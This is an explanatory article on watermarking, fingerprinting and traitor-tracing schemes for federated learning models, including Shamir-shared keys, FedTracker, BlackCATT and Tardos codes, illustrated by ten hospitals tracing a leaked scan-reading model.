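*Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026) uses a single watermark whose key no member ever holds. It splits the key so that any t of the K members can test a suspect model together, while a smaller group can neither run the test nor work out the key. The paper's example is five hospitals with t = 3.

The key, τ, is a long list of random numbers that represents a direction in the space of weights. A trusted dealer splits it among the members using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose one number in the key is 7, there are three members, and t = 2. The dealer draws a straight line with a height of 7 at x = 0 and a random slope, say 2. Member 1 gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 9, member 2 gets 11 and member 3 gets 13. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read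 off the 7. One member alone can't, because a line through a single point can have any slope, and so any height at x = 0. For t = 3 the dealer uses a parabola, and for larger t a curve of degree t − 1. The real scheme does this arithmetic with a finite set of whole numbers, so that fewer than t shares reveal nothing about the number. The dealer repeats this for every number in the key and then deletes the key.

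The members can also recover the 7 by multiplying their shares by public coefficients and adding up the results. For three members who all take part, the coefficients are 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 9 − 3 × 11 + 1 × 13 = 27 − 33 + 13 = 7

This is what makes it possible to embed a key that nobody knows. In each round, a hospital trains the model on its own scans, adds its piece (27, −33 or 13 in the example) multiplied by a common strength s, and sends the result through secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the coordinator see only the total. The pieces add up to the key, so the new version is

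θ = average of the trained weights + (s/K)τ

All members' contributions now point in the same direction. Each member proposes a strength that grows with the size of its recent changes to the model, and s is the sum of these proposals. Dividing s by K gives their average, so the mark doesn't fade as the coalition grows. If some members miss a round, the others use different coefficients. If fewer than t members take part, they leave the mark out of that round.

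A coalition without a dealer it trusts can create the key itself. Each member draws its own random curve, sends every other member one point on it, and adds up the points it receives. The key is the sum of everyone's random numbers, and no member ever sees it. The number of messages grows with the square of the number of members, but it is still small for ten hospitals.

### Running the test

To test the firm's model, the hospitals measure how closely its weights θ line up with the key:

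cos(θ, τ) = (θ · τ) / (|θ| |τ|)

Here θ · τ means multiplying each weight by the matching number in the key and adding up the products, and the vertical bars denote length. The cosine is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The hospitals can calculate the cosine without putting the key together. Each works out θ · (its own share), a single number, and a weighted sum of t such numbers gives θ · τ.

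They then express the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above what chance would produce:

z = (cos(θ, τ) − μ) / σ

Bakr and colleagues estimated μ and σ by comparing unmarked networks with random keys. For one set of pictures, the mean was −0.0001 and the standard deviation was 0.0101, so a suspect with a cosine of 0.0605 would have a z-score of 6. They count a model as marked if its z-score is at least 4, which should happen for about 3.2 in 100,000 unrelated models. Their 10,000 comparisons per set of pictures are too few to confirm such a small probability directly, but the figure is credible because the cosine between any fixed list of thousands of weights and a random key follows the bell curve very closely.

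The choice of t affects both who can block a test and who can remove the mark. With t = 10, member 7 could block any test of its customer's model by refusing to take part. With t = 2, member 7 and one ally could recover the key and remove the mark. With t = 6, the other nine hospitals could run the test even if three of them refused, and five hospitals together would still know nothing about the key. Members that resign may take their shares with them, so a shrinking coalition should issue new shares before it has fewer than t members.

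Bakr and colleagues state that the design assumes members follow the protocol during training. A dishonest member could spoil the mark by sending noise in place of its piece. In the example, leaving out the 13 changes the total from 7 to −6, so one member can do damage far greater than its share of the work. Secure aggregation would also hide which member did it. The hospitals could at least discover the problem by testing each new version themselves, which they should do anyway.

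### How well does the shared mark work?

Bakr and colleagues trained networks for 300 rounds on three standard image datasets, with coalitions of 4 to 128 members. They compared one shared mark with separate marks embedded by each member. The separate marks fell below the detection threshold once there were 16 members, even though they were four times as strong as the shared mark, which was still detectable with 128 members.

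The strength setting, c, determines what the mark costs in accuracy. With 32 members, the results were:

| Pictures | No mark | c = 0.025 | c = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 88.08% | 87.93% | 86.89% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 61.33% | 61.31% | 58.80% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 53.98% | 53.67% | 52.59% |

The losses from the mark are negligible at c = 0.025, where they are smaller than the differences between repeated runs of the same experiment, but not at c = 0.1.

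The mark was attacked only in tests with 32 members. It remained detectable after 90% of the weights were deleted, after the weights were rounded to 4 bits, and after 100 passes of further training on up to a fifth of the original training data. Distillation removed it, as expected for a mark in the weights, but the distilled model was a poor imitation when the attacker had less than a fifth of the training data. A hospital that held a fifth of all the scans would be close to the point where distillation becomes worthwhile.

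The attack that best fits member 7 is one by an insider who has kept every version of the model. The mark pushes each version in the same direction, so the insider can estimate that direction from the sequence and train against it. According to the paper's abstract, the mark stays above the threshold under this attack. But the appendix shows that the z-score can fall below 4, though by then the model has lost a great deal of accuracy. Bakr and colleagues do not prove that a better estimate is impossible, and every member in their tests had similar data, which ten hospitals are unlikely to have.

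The largest obstacle for the hospitals is that this is a white-box check, so they can only run it if an employee of the firm, or perhaps a court, gives them the weights. If they expect to test the model through an online service, they also need triggers. Splitting the key to a set of triggers is less useful, because whoever runs the test has to send the actual triggers to the service.

### Marks from members who train in turn

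In a TCLearn coalition, members train the model one after another, so a mark has to survive later members' training. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) studies this problem for language models that pass from one developer to the next. Each developer trains the model and adds its own mark, and all earlier marks should stay readable.

The method is related to Uchida's. A contributor's key selects a group of weights for each bit and gives every weight in the group a plus or minus sign. The signed sum of the group should be at least 0.5 for a 1 and at most −0.5 for a 0. Suppose the sum for a 1 is only 0.1 and the contributor may change four of the weights. The sum is 0.4 short, so each of the four moves by 0.1 in the direction of its sign. This requires no training. Beforehand, the contributor picks out weights that matter to the model's work and that common changes are unlikely to disturb.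 The contributor puts copies of each bit in many parts of the network, and the parts with the largest sums count most when someone reads the message. To check a mark, a contributor needs only a key and the current model.

Zhang and colleagues built chains with four marks of 32 bits each and three rounds of further training on medical, legal or mathematical text. They read every bit of every mark correctly at every stage, in models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. In a longer test, they could read all the marks from 12 contributors. Two older methods did much worse. With one, several earlier marks matched on fewer than half of their bits, which is no better than guessing. The average score on three general language tests fell from 47.51% before the first mark to 47.30% at the end of a medical chain, and most of that drop followed a round of training rather than a mark.

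These marks probably coexist because no averaging step weakens them. Each contributor writes its mark into the current model at full strength, and marks with different keys are mostly stored in different weights. Changing the weights after training also did far less harm here than in Uchida's experiment, presumably because 32 bits is very little to store in 125 million weights.

The false match rate is less impressive. Zhang and colleagues accept a mark if 24 of its 32 bits match, and one of their 200 tests with a wrong key passed, which is close to the 0.35% expected by chance. Anyone who tries ten wrong keys on a model would have up to a 3.5% chance of a match. Requiring 27 bits would reduce the rate for a single key to about 1 in 18,000. Every mark would still have passed when Zhang and colleagues deleted 60% of the weights at random, since the worst match was exactly 27 bits. They report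 a miss rate of zero, but they measured it in only four tests, so the true rate could be almost 50%.

Further training can damage the marks if the learning rate (the size of the steps that training takes) is unusually high. Every bit was correct after training at normal rates, but 9% were wrong at ten times the highest normal rate, and 22% at a thousand times. All the tests used one family of language models, and reading a mark requires the model's weights.

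A contributor's mark, like the user ID in a ledger block, shows who trained the model and not who leaked it, but the marks can help date the leak. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 have trained the model in turn and member 4 is next. If the firm's model has the first three marks but not the fourth, the copy probably left the coalition before member 4 added its mark. The hospitals would then know which entries in the download journal to check.

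### Recognising a model that nobody marked

All of these methods require the hospitals to have planted something before the leak. If they didn't, they can still use a fingerprint, which requires only their own file of version 40.

Some fingerprints rely on the boundaries between a model's classes. These boundaries depend on the details of training, so two networks with the same accuracy will agree on clear cases and differ on many borderline ones. The hospitals can therefore look for scans that version 40 only just classifies as one finding rather than another, or alter ordinary scans until they reach that point. They record version 40's answers, send the same scans to the firm's service and count how many answers match. A model descended from version 40 should agree with it much more often than an independent one. ETSI cites *IPGuard*, which Cao, Jia and Gong published in 2021, as a method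 that identifies a model by its boundary alone. It doesn't affect accuracy, because nobody changes the model.

The drawback of using borderline scans is that the hospitals cannot calculate the false match rate in advance. They can for triggers, because they draw the labels at random and an unrelated model will agree a tenth of the time. The answers for borderline scans come from version 40 itself, and another good model may agree with many of them because they are right. The hospitals have to measure how often this happens by testing models known to be independent. If they test 30 and none matches, the true rate could still be as high as 10%. The hospitals formed the coalition because good models were hard to build, so they may struggle to find even 30 independent ones that read the same kind of scan.

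Distillation also complicates recognition, because an imitation's decision boundaries may differ slightly from the original's. ETSI mentions that an ensemble, a group of several models, can help. The hospitals could train some imitations of version 40 and some independent models, then keep only the scans on which the imitations' outputs match version 40's and the independent models' outputs don't.

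Other fingerprints are in the weights. Two networks that start from different random numbers end up with weights that have little in common, even if they learn the same task, so a small angle between the firm's weights and those of version 40 makes independent development hard to believe. If the firm has shuffled the units within each layer to hide the resemblance, the hospitals can feed the same scans to both networks, see which units respond alike and put the firm's units back in order.

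Weights can also match when nothing was copied, because many developers start training from a public model. If the hospitals and the firm both started from the same one, their weights would be similar even if the firm had never seen version 40. The hospitals should then subtract the public model's weights from both and compare what each side's own training added. Similarity also doesn't show which model came first, so the hospitals would still need the dates in their ledger if the firm claimed that they had copied its work.

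A fingerprint identifies a family of models. Versions 39 and 41 share most of version 40's fingerprint, and so does any model that a member has legitimately built from these versions. The ten hospitals' copies of version 40 have the same fingerprint, so testing more borderline scans or comparing weights more exactly cannot distinguish member 7's copy from the others.

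## How can a leaked copy be traced to the member who received it?

To trace a leaked copy to member 7, the coordinator has to put a different recipient watermark into each of the ten copies of version 40 before sending them out, and record which hospital got which copy.

### One leaker

The coordinator can generate a random string of bits for each hospital and write it into the weights of that hospital's copy, just as it would write an ownership watermark. If the hospitals later obtain the firm's model, they read out its string and compare it with the ten strings on file.

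Suppose the strings are 128 bits long, and the firm's further training has changed the weights enough for one bit in ten to come out wrong. The recovered string should then differ from member 7's in about 13 places. The other nine hospitals' strings are unrelated to it, so each of their bits matches half the time, and they should differ from it in about 64 places. If the hospitals accuse a member only when its string differs from the recovered one in 32 places or fewer, the probability of accusing a particular innocent hospital is about 7 in a billion. The probability of missing member 7 is about 3 in 10 million.

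Strings this long can be recognised even with many wrong bits, but enough damage will still make recognition unreliable. If one bit in four came out wrong, member 7's string would contain about 32 errors, and the hospitals would fail to recognise it nearly half the time.

The threshold also protects members when the suspect model never came from the coalition, because even the closest of the ten strings would then typically differ in about 55 places.

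### Two marks in every copy

In *FedTracker* (2022), Shao, Yang and colleagues described what they believed to be the first federated learning scheme that could both prove ownership and trace a leak. Every copy of the model contains the same triggers, which the coalition can check by querying it. Each copy also has its own string in its weights, called a "local fingerprint". The hospitals would first query the firm's service with the triggers, use the result to argue for access to the weights, and then read the string.

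In each round, the coordinator averages the members' model updates and trains the triggers into the result. It then makes one copy per member, adjusts a few weights in each copy until that member's string is readable, and sends the copies out. Averaging in the next round dilutes the strings, so the coordinator has to write them again.

Each member has a different secret matrix for reading its string. Each bit in the string is the sign of a sum, and FedTracker compares members using the sums as well as the signs, because two members can easily tie on the number of wrong bits but almost never on sums with many decimal places. With separate matrices, a single set of weights could satisfy every member's string at once and implicate everybody. Shao and colleagues guard against this by giving the strings more bits in total than there are weights to carry them. For example, ten hospitals with 128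 bits each would have to use fewer than 1,280 weights.

The triggers caused more trouble than the strings, because the coordinator has no training data to mix with them. When Shao and colleagues applied an older method, WAFFLE, to a network trained by ten members, the network's accuracy on ten classes of pictures fell from 86.79% to 27.91%. They attribute part of the drop to batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to the range that its usual inputs produce. Triggers made of noise disrupt that range, so FedTracker freezes these layers while it trains the triggers. The coordinator also keeps a running total of the members' past updates, which roughly indicates the direction that improves the model's ordinary work, and removes any part of the trigger training that works against that direction.

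Shao and colleagues tested FedTracker on four networks and three image datasets, with up to 50 members. The member that had received the copy got the highest score every time, and the marks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Every test used a copy that some member had received, so the results don't measure how often FedTracker would accuse a member over an unrelated model. The common triggers have to rule out unrelated models first. Shao and colleagues also did not consider attacks involving collusion.

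### A trigger word for each member

FedTracker needs the weights of a suspected copy to identify the member who received it. Zhao and colleagues designed EmbTracker to identify the member through queries alone, for language models. A language model first looks up each token (roughly, a word) in a table. Llama-2-7B's table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each.

In EmbTracker, the coordinator picks a trigger word before training starts and trains only that word's row in the model's embedding table, until the model gives an agreed answer whenever the word appears. The coordinator then picks a different word for each member and copies the trained row into that word's place in the member's table. Each member's copy now gives the agreed answer to its own word and treats the other members' words normally. To trace a leak, the tester puts each member's word into a set of prompts. EmbTracker attributes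 the leak to a member if that member's word produces the agreed answer at least 90% of the time and no other member's word does.

The coordinator trains the special row only once, however many members there are. The members' own training doesn't change it, because they adjust small added modules and leave the table as it is.

Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme with ten members over 20 rounds, using BERT, Llama-2-7B and a model that handles both pictures and text. They used eleven datasets, with the data spread evenly or unevenly among members. The right word worked in 95.2% to 100% of prompts. Wrong words worked less than 10% of the time on the two question-answering datasets for which they plotted this. Zhao and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as typically 1–2%, though on one set of questions about pictures accuracy fell further, from 49.74% to 46.30%.

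The mark looks easy to find for anyone who knows about it, because the rest of the table is the same as in the published Llama-2-7B. A member could compare the two tables, spot the changed row and restore the original. Zhao and colleagues assume that members are unaware of the watermarking, which is optimistic for a published method. The hospitals could not use this mark, because a network that only reads scans has no table of words.

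### Copies that differ but still train together

Recipient watermarks complicate training because each hospital trains a slightly different model, so the coordinator has to combine updates that are not exactly compatible.

If the marks are in the weights, the coordinator can average everything and write the marks again, as FedTracker does. This works badly for marks in a model's behaviour. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that retraining triggers into a fresh average tends either to damage the model's ordinary work or to leave the triggers too weak to detect. Their scheme, BlackCATT, therefore never merges the copies. It averages only the changes that the members made, and adds the result to every copy:

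new copy of member j = old copy of member j + average change

Suppose a weight is 0.31 in member 7's copy and 0.29 in member 4's. Training moves them to 0.33 and 0.30, increases of 0.02 and 0.01. The coordinator adds the average increase, 0.015, to both old values and gets 0.325 and 0.305. Both weights now reflect training on both hospitals' scans, and they still differ by the 0.02 that holds part of the mark.

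Over many rounds, however, the copies can drift so far apart that a change that improves one makes another worse. Networks with batch normalisation are affected most. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues deal with this by having the coordinator run 500 pictures of paintings through all the copies and train each copy to give nearly the same outputs as their average. The paintings are unrelated to the model's task, so a coordinator without any scans could do the same.

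Updates can also spread the marks between members. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024), in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, point out that each member trains a marked copy, so its update probably contains traces of its mark, which averaging passes on to everyone else. For marks in the weights, they prevent this by giving each member a direction at right angles to the others and, when writing a member's mark, cancelling any component along the other members' directions. They had no equivalent remedy for triggers.

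Giving each member a different mark also means trusting the coordinator with more information. The coordinator doesn't have to see any individual hospital's update, and FedTracker's coordinator sees only the combined result. But a coordinator that writes ten different marks knows which copy each hospital holds, so it could leak member 7's copy itself or frame member 7. Bakr and colleagues' split key gives no one that much knowledge, but it uses the same mark for all members, so the mark can't identify who leaked a copy.

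### What two members can do together

Suppose members 7 and 4 average their copies weight by weight and give the firm the result. Averaging requires no scans and almost no computing power, and the merged model should read scans about as well as either copy because the copies differ mainly in their marks. One organisation could do this alone if it had joined as two members, such as a hospital group that enrolled two of its sites. Few federated learning designs address this attack, but ZK-Trace by Karim and colleagues does.

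The damage from averaging depends on where the marks are. With 128-bit strings and one reading matrix for all members, the two strings agree on about 64 bits, which averaging preserves. On the other 64, one copy has a positive sum and the other a negative one, so the two roughly cancel and the sign of what remains is random. The merged string therefore differs from each colluder's string in about 32 places, which is the threshold, so the hospitals might accuse one of them, both or neither. They could raise the threshold to 40 places, but the probability of accusing a particular innocent hospital would rise to about 1.4 in 100,000.

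Two members who colluded could remove EmbTracker's marks completely. If they compared their tables, they would find two rows that differ, with the same strange list of numbers under a different word in each copy. They could then keep the normal version of each row and have a clean table. Zhao and colleagues state that they assume members don't collude.

The effect of merging copies is hardest to predict for triggers. For a certain trigger, member 7's copy might answer "fracture" and member 4's "cyst". Each copy learned its odd answer through small adjustments to its weights, and averaging the two copies leaves both sets of adjustments at half strength. The merged network may well answer "healthy", which would not implicate any member.

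In the 2024 tests by Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 100 members trained a small network to read handwritten digits. With ordinary trigger training, the copies learned to give the agreed answers to their triggers. But when two random members averaged their copies, the trigger test identified neither member in 497 of 500 trials, and with six colluders it failed in all 500.

### What colluders can't change

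Researchers who traced leaked documents and software met this problem long before anyone shared neural networks. Most of their solutions rest on the marking assumption, which *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) sets out. Under this assumption, colluders who compare their copies can find and change the marks that differ, but they can't change a mark that is the same in all their copies. For triggers, this means the merged model has to answer with a label that at least one colluder's copy would have given. Members 7 and 4 could then get "fracture" or "cyst" from their merged model, but never "healthy".

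Even if the assumption holds, no fixed set of strings can make tracing certain, a result that the same work credits to Dan Boneh and James Shaw. Suppose member 4 has the string 100, member 7 has 010 and member 9 has 001, and the leaked copy contains 000. Members 4 and 7 could have made it, because their strings agree that the third bit is 0 and they can set the other two bits to either value. Members 4 and 9 could also have made it, as could members 7 and 9. No member belongs to all three pairs, so any accusation might be wrong. A coalition that wants to trace colluders has to accept some rate of false accusations and try to make it very small.

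### Keeping score with Tardos codes

Gabor Tardos found an efficient way to do this in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes* (2003), using codes with only the labels 0 and 1. *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* (Skoric and Oosterwijk, 2012) analyses a version for any number of labels, which suits a network that chooses between ten findings.

All the hospitals' copies get the same triggers but learn different answers to them. For each trigger, the coordinator secretly draws a probability for every label, such as 50% for "cyst" and 10% for "fracture". It then draws each hospital's label according to these probabilities. Some labels will be common among the hospitals and others rare, but colluders can't tell which, so they can't pick the answers that would incriminate them least.

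To test the firm's model, the hospitals send it the triggers and keep a score for every member. If the model answers with a label whose probability was p, the scores change as follows:

- a member with that label gains √((1 − p)/p)
- a member with any other label loses √(p/(1 − p))

For p = 0.1, a match adds √9 = 3 and a mismatch subtracts √(1/9) = 1/3. An innocent member matches one time in ten, so its expected gain is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0. This expected gain is zero for every p. A match on a rare label adds more because it is less likely to be a coincidence.

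The table shows four triggers for a model that members 7 and 4 have merged. Member 2 is innocent.

| The firm's model answers | p | Member 7 | Member 4 | Member 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fracture | 0.10 | match, +3.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Cyst | 0.50 | −1.00 | match, +1.00 | match, +1.00 |
| Nodule | 0.20 | match, +2.00 | match, +2.00 | −0.50 |
| Healthy | 0.05 | −0.23 | match, +4.36 | −0.23 |
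| Total | | 3.77 | 7.03 | −0.06 |

Four triggers are far too few for an accusation. The formula also gives an innocent member's score a standard deviation of 1 per trigger, whatever the value of p, so after 250 triggers an innocent score will typically be within about 16 of zero. BlackCATT uses a cautious threshold, which is about 141 for ten labels, 250 triggers and a false accusation rate of one in a million. A lone leaker whose copy gave all its agreed answers would score roughly 600 on average.

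### How many positions does a code need?

A code that has to catch more colluders needs more triggers, because the colluders share the evidence between them. The reasoning is simplest with two labels. After m positions (triggers, in this case), an innocent score has a standard deviation of √m. To keep the probability of accusing any of n innocent members below ε, the threshold has to be about √(2m ln(n/ε)). The scores of c colluders together rise by about 2/π, or 0.64, per position, so each colluder can expect 2m/(πc). Setting this equal to the threshold gives the length:

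2m/(πc) = √(2m ln(n/ε)), so m = (π²/2) c² ln(n/ε)

Doubling the number of colluders therefore makes the code four times as long, while the number of members counts only through a logarithm.

Tardos's original formula had 100 in place of π²/2, which is about 4.9. *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes* gives the miss rate that his length guarantees, which is below ε^(c/4), or one in a thousand for two colluders if ε is one in a million (the 2009 paper calls it the probability of a false negative). According to *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* (2012), Thijs Laarhoven and Benne de Weger got the constant down to π²/2 for large groups of colluders, and Huang and Moulin showed that no code can do better than 2 ln 2, or about 1.4. For ten members and a false accusation rate of one in a million, the formulas give these lengths:

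| Constant | 2 colluders | 5 colluders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (Tardos) | 6,447 | 40,295 |
| π²/2 | 318 | 1,989 |
| 2 ln 2 (minimum) | 89 | 559 |

The lower two rows are approximate, since the constants were derived for large numbers of colluders. With 1,000 members instead of ten, every length would rise by just 29%. More labels also help, because each answer then gives more information.

### The first tests on neural networks

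In *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) used Tardos-based codes for triggers, to their knowledge for the first time. They trained 100 copies of a small digit-reading network with 1,000 shared triggers, without using federated learning.

Sharing triggers among members reduced the number of queries needed to find one leaker among 100 to 18. Separate triggers for each member would take about 600 queries on average, because the tester would have to try every member's set. Using fewer queries helps the hospitals because the firm may charge for each one or notice a long series of strange ones.

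The marking assumption held fairly well. When two members averaged their copies, the merged network gave an answer that belonged to neither of them for 4.3% of triggers. With six colluders, the figure was 5.6%. The test still identified a guilty member every time. Tracing worked only if all the copies started from the same random weights.

In federated learning, the plain version of this method produced the 497 failures in 500. According to Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, the likely cause was that the network stored its triggers in a way that strongly activated very few units. They added dropout, which randomly switches off some units (here a fifth) at each training step so that the network can't rely on a handful. With dropout, the test identified a colluder in every trial and needed fewer than half of the triggers.

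Identifying one colluder doesn't identify the others, so both studies put a second mark in the weights, for use once the coalition has gained access to them. Each member has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. If two members average their copies, the resulting mark lies halfway between their directions and has a cosine of 0.71 with each. With six colluders the cosine is 0.41, and for innocent members it is close to 0. In the 2024 tests, a threshold of 0.11 identified all six colluders without accusing anyone else, even after the colluders had deleted most of the network's units.

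### Rehearsing the collusion

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found when developing BlackCATT that dropout didn't solve the problem for larger networks. They instead had the coordinator, which holds every copy, try out a collusion before any member does.

When the coordinator trains member 7's copy on its labels, it also picks five other members at random, averages member 7's copy with each of theirs and sends the triggers to the five merged networks. It then adjusts member 7's copy to reduce this total:

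L = error of member 7's copy on its own labels + 0.1 × (sum of five collusion errors)

The collusion error for each merged network is its error on member 7's labels or its error on the partner's labels, whichever is smaller. The coordinator accepts either set of labels because either one is evidence against a guilty member. In effect, the coordinator trains the copies to obey the marking assumption.

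The triggers start out as random noise, and after each round the coordinator also adjusts their pixels slightly to make the agreed answers easier for all the copies to learn. Smaller differences between the copies are then enough to carry the marks, and the copies can be traced sooner.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested this with 20 members, ten of whom trained in each round, and 250 triggers. They used two networks, VGG16 with ten classes of pictures and ResNet18 with a hundred. They measured each miss rate on 100 random collusions. The table gives the results for the final triggers, from round 1,500, against copies from that round and earlier ones.

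| Round of the leaked copies | Ten classes: accuracy | Missed, 2 colluders | Missed, 5 colluders | Hundred classes: accuracy | Missed, 2 colluders | Missed, 5 colluders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |
| 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 94% | 69.4% | 0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 87.6% | 0% | 81% | 69.7% | 0% | 11% |
| 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

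The bottom row's result for two colluders is impressive, although with no misses in 100 trials the true miss rate could still be up to 3%. Five colluders escaped more than half the time with ten classes and never with a hundred. The networks also differed, but a hundred possible labels should make each answer more informative, as the theory predicts. A scan reader that chooses between ten findings is closer to the ten-class setting, where tracing was weaker. But five colluders would be half of the hospitals' coalition, which seems much less likely than two.

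The colluders in the table all averaged their copies. The scheme also mostly worked when colluders built a model by taking each whole layer from one of their copies at random. When they pruned the merged model and trained it further on their combined data, the test would still probably identify one of them if there were up to three colluders and ten classes, or up to four colluders and a hundred classes.

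### Stealing an early version

Member 7 could escape tracing much more easily by stealing the model early, as the top row of the table shows. At round 250, the ten-class network was only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than at the end of training, but two colluders who stole it then escaped every time. With a hundred classes, the network was 1.3 points less accurate at that round, and the colluders escaped 72% of the time. The model gets close to its final accuracy many rounds before the marks can survive collusion.

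Saving the old triggers helps. Testing copies from round 250 with the triggers from that round lowers the miss rate for two colluders from 100% to 63% with ten classes and from 72% to 8% with a hundred. But the hospitals may not know which version the firm has, in which case they would have to try several sets. Each extra set requires more queries and adds another chance of accusing an innocent member.

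The coordinator can also adjust the triggers more often from the start. In the hundred-class setting, adjusting them five times per round instead of once brought the miss rate for two colluders down to 50% by round 125 rather than round 255. The model was 64.9% accurate at that point instead of 67.7%, so it was less worth stealing. The extra adjustments lowered final accuracy by one point, from 70.5% to 69.5%.

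Members of a federated coalition need the early versions of the model in order to train it, so those versions can't be held back. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González suggested in 2024 that the marks should be reliable by the time the shared model becomes better than what a member could train alone. In their digit-reading test, that point came at 85.91% accuracy. The shared model would pass that point very early for a hospital with few scans, so the ten hospitals should probably set the deadline by the member with the fewest scans.

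### How often would BlackCATT accuse the innocent?

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues capped the false accusation rate at one in a million and saw no false accusations in their main experiments. To get a measurable rate, they repeated the test with a limit of 10%. After real leaks, the test named the wrong member in at most 1% of trials with 20 members and 4.2% with 40. They also tested 250 networks unrelated to the coalition, and the test wrongly accused a member in 8.4% of those cases.

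All these rates are below the limit of 10%, but they don't confirm that the limit of one in a million holds. The formula for the threshold assumes that the triggers are independent of the labels, but BlackCATT adjusts the triggers to fit the labels. A trigger might therefore resemble one of its labels closely enough for an unrelated network to give the same answer. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues acknowledge this. They also rejected the setting for the label probabilities that worked best in the 2023 study, because in some cases it led to false accusations against particular members.

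In BlackCATT's tests, all 20 members had similar data, but a children's hospital and a cancer centre do not. The triggers look like coloured noise, so the firm could easily spot them, and triggers based on natural pictures worked less well. BlackCATT also works only for networks that sort their inputs into classes, so the hospitals would have to adapt it for a model that outlines organs.

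## Do the marks survive changes to the model?

Lugan and colleagues, who designed TCLearn, considered recipient watermarks in 2019 and doubted that they would last. They suggested adding moderate noise to the weights in a hidden pattern each time a member requests the model, then logging the pattern with the date and the member's name. But a network still works after slight changes to its weights, so a leaker could alter them enough to spoil the pattern and keep a useful model. Training on new data could also damage the pattern.

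The coordinator can add a mark without harming the model because the model still works well after small changes, but the firm can use the same tolerance to try to remove the mark. The hospitals therefore need a mark that the firm can't destroy without changing the model enough to harm it.

### What can happen to version 40

*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the possible changes into three groups. Model modification alters the weights, model extraction trains a new model to imitate the old one, and input preprocessing alters the inputs before they reach the model. The firm could do any of these innocently, for example by rounding the weights to save memory, distilling a smaller model to run on cheaper computers, or compressing the scans that clinics upload.

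Four common modifications leave most of a weight mark intact. The mark is a set of weighted sums, and added noise pushes some terms up and others down, so most of the noise cancels out. If a row of the secret matrix has length 1 and the firm adds noise with a standard deviation of s to each of 4,800 weights, the weights move a total distance of about 69s, but the sum for that row moves by only about s. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, acts much like noise because the rounding errors go in both directions. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, which usually contribute least to the sums. Further training moves the weights in a definite direction, but that direction depends on the firm's scans and is mostly unrelated to the rows of the secret matrix.

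It is harder to predict whether triggers will survive. The firm's scans include no triggers, so further training on them neither corrects the agreed answers nor reinforces them. Pruning and rounding may change these answers sooner than ordinary ones, because a network typically learns a class from thousands of examples and a trigger from one. Input preprocessing can stop a trigger from working without changing the model, but it doesn't affect a white-box check.

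Merging takes the average of version 40 and a related model. If the other model is unmarked, every sum moves halfway to its unmarked value, and the weaker bits may flip.

Distillation preserves only the model's behaviour. The new network usually starts from random weights, so the sums that carried the mark are random too. Triggers carry over only if the answers the new network learns from reflect them.

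A mark only needs to survive changes that leave the model worth using. Lukas and colleagues call a removal effective if it eliminates the mark and keeps the model's accuracy high, and efficient if it takes few resources compared with training a model from scratch.

### Two places for a recipient watermark

In September 2026, Karim and colleagues tested their own scheme, ZK-Trace, and five earlier ones against the same set of changes. They divided one set of recordings among ten simulated stations that monitor satellite navigation, and turned the recordings into 100,000 small four-channel images of six kinds of interference. They repeated the tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes.

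During training, each station writes a public 128-bit string into the shared model. These strings show who contributed to the model, but they are the same in every copy, so the coordinator uses its own data to train a different secret string into each station's copy when it issues the model. The secret strings form a Tardos code with the labels 0 and 1, which lets the coordinator score a suspect model against every station.

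ZK-Trace has two possible carriers for the secret string:

- The weight carrier consists of 4,800 scale factors in the network's batch normalisation layers. Each of its 512 bits is the sign of a weighted sum of these factors.
- The feature carrier uses the 512 numbers, called features, to which the network reduces an input before it picks a class. The tester feeds in 2,048 fixed probe inputs and reads one bit from each, the sign of a weighted sum of its features.

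Both carriers require a white-box check.

The main test of the weight carrier used sixteen simulated coalitions, each with ten single copies and 45 possible pairs. The program identified the right station for all 160 single copies and at least one culprit for 712 of the 720 averaged pairs, and it never named an innocent station. All eight misses were on CIFAR-10. Before naming a station, the program calculates an upper limit on the probability that an innocent station would score as high, and it allows a probability of at most one in a thousand per investigation. The 880 tests are too few to confirm such a low rate of false accusations directly, so the claim depends on the calculation. The calculation assumes that the leaked model, and the way it was chosen for testing, reveal nothing about the innocent stations' strings.

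Karim and colleagues designed the weight carrier for two colluders, and it was less reliable with larger groups. It traced 95% of sampled groups of three on the station data and 75% on CIFAR-10. The feature carrier traced every sampled group of up to five on the station data and up to eight on CIFAR-10. In the same tests, DeepMarks, a comparison scheme based on an older code, wrongly identified innocent members as colluders in half of the groups.

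The scheme puts the secret strings only in the issued copies, not in the shared model that the stations train. If version 40 is an intermediate version from training, member 7's copy has no recipient watermark. To prevent this, the coordinator would have to mark the copies in every round, as FedTracker does.

Differences between sites could also make the marks less reliable. When Karim and colleagues altered the signal strength and noise to imitate different receivers, tracing still succeeded in all 100 trials. But the success rate on the stricter test, naming the owner and nobody else, fell to little better than chance. Hospitals with different scanners should run a similar test on their own data before they accuse anyone.

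### Damage to the mark and damage to the model

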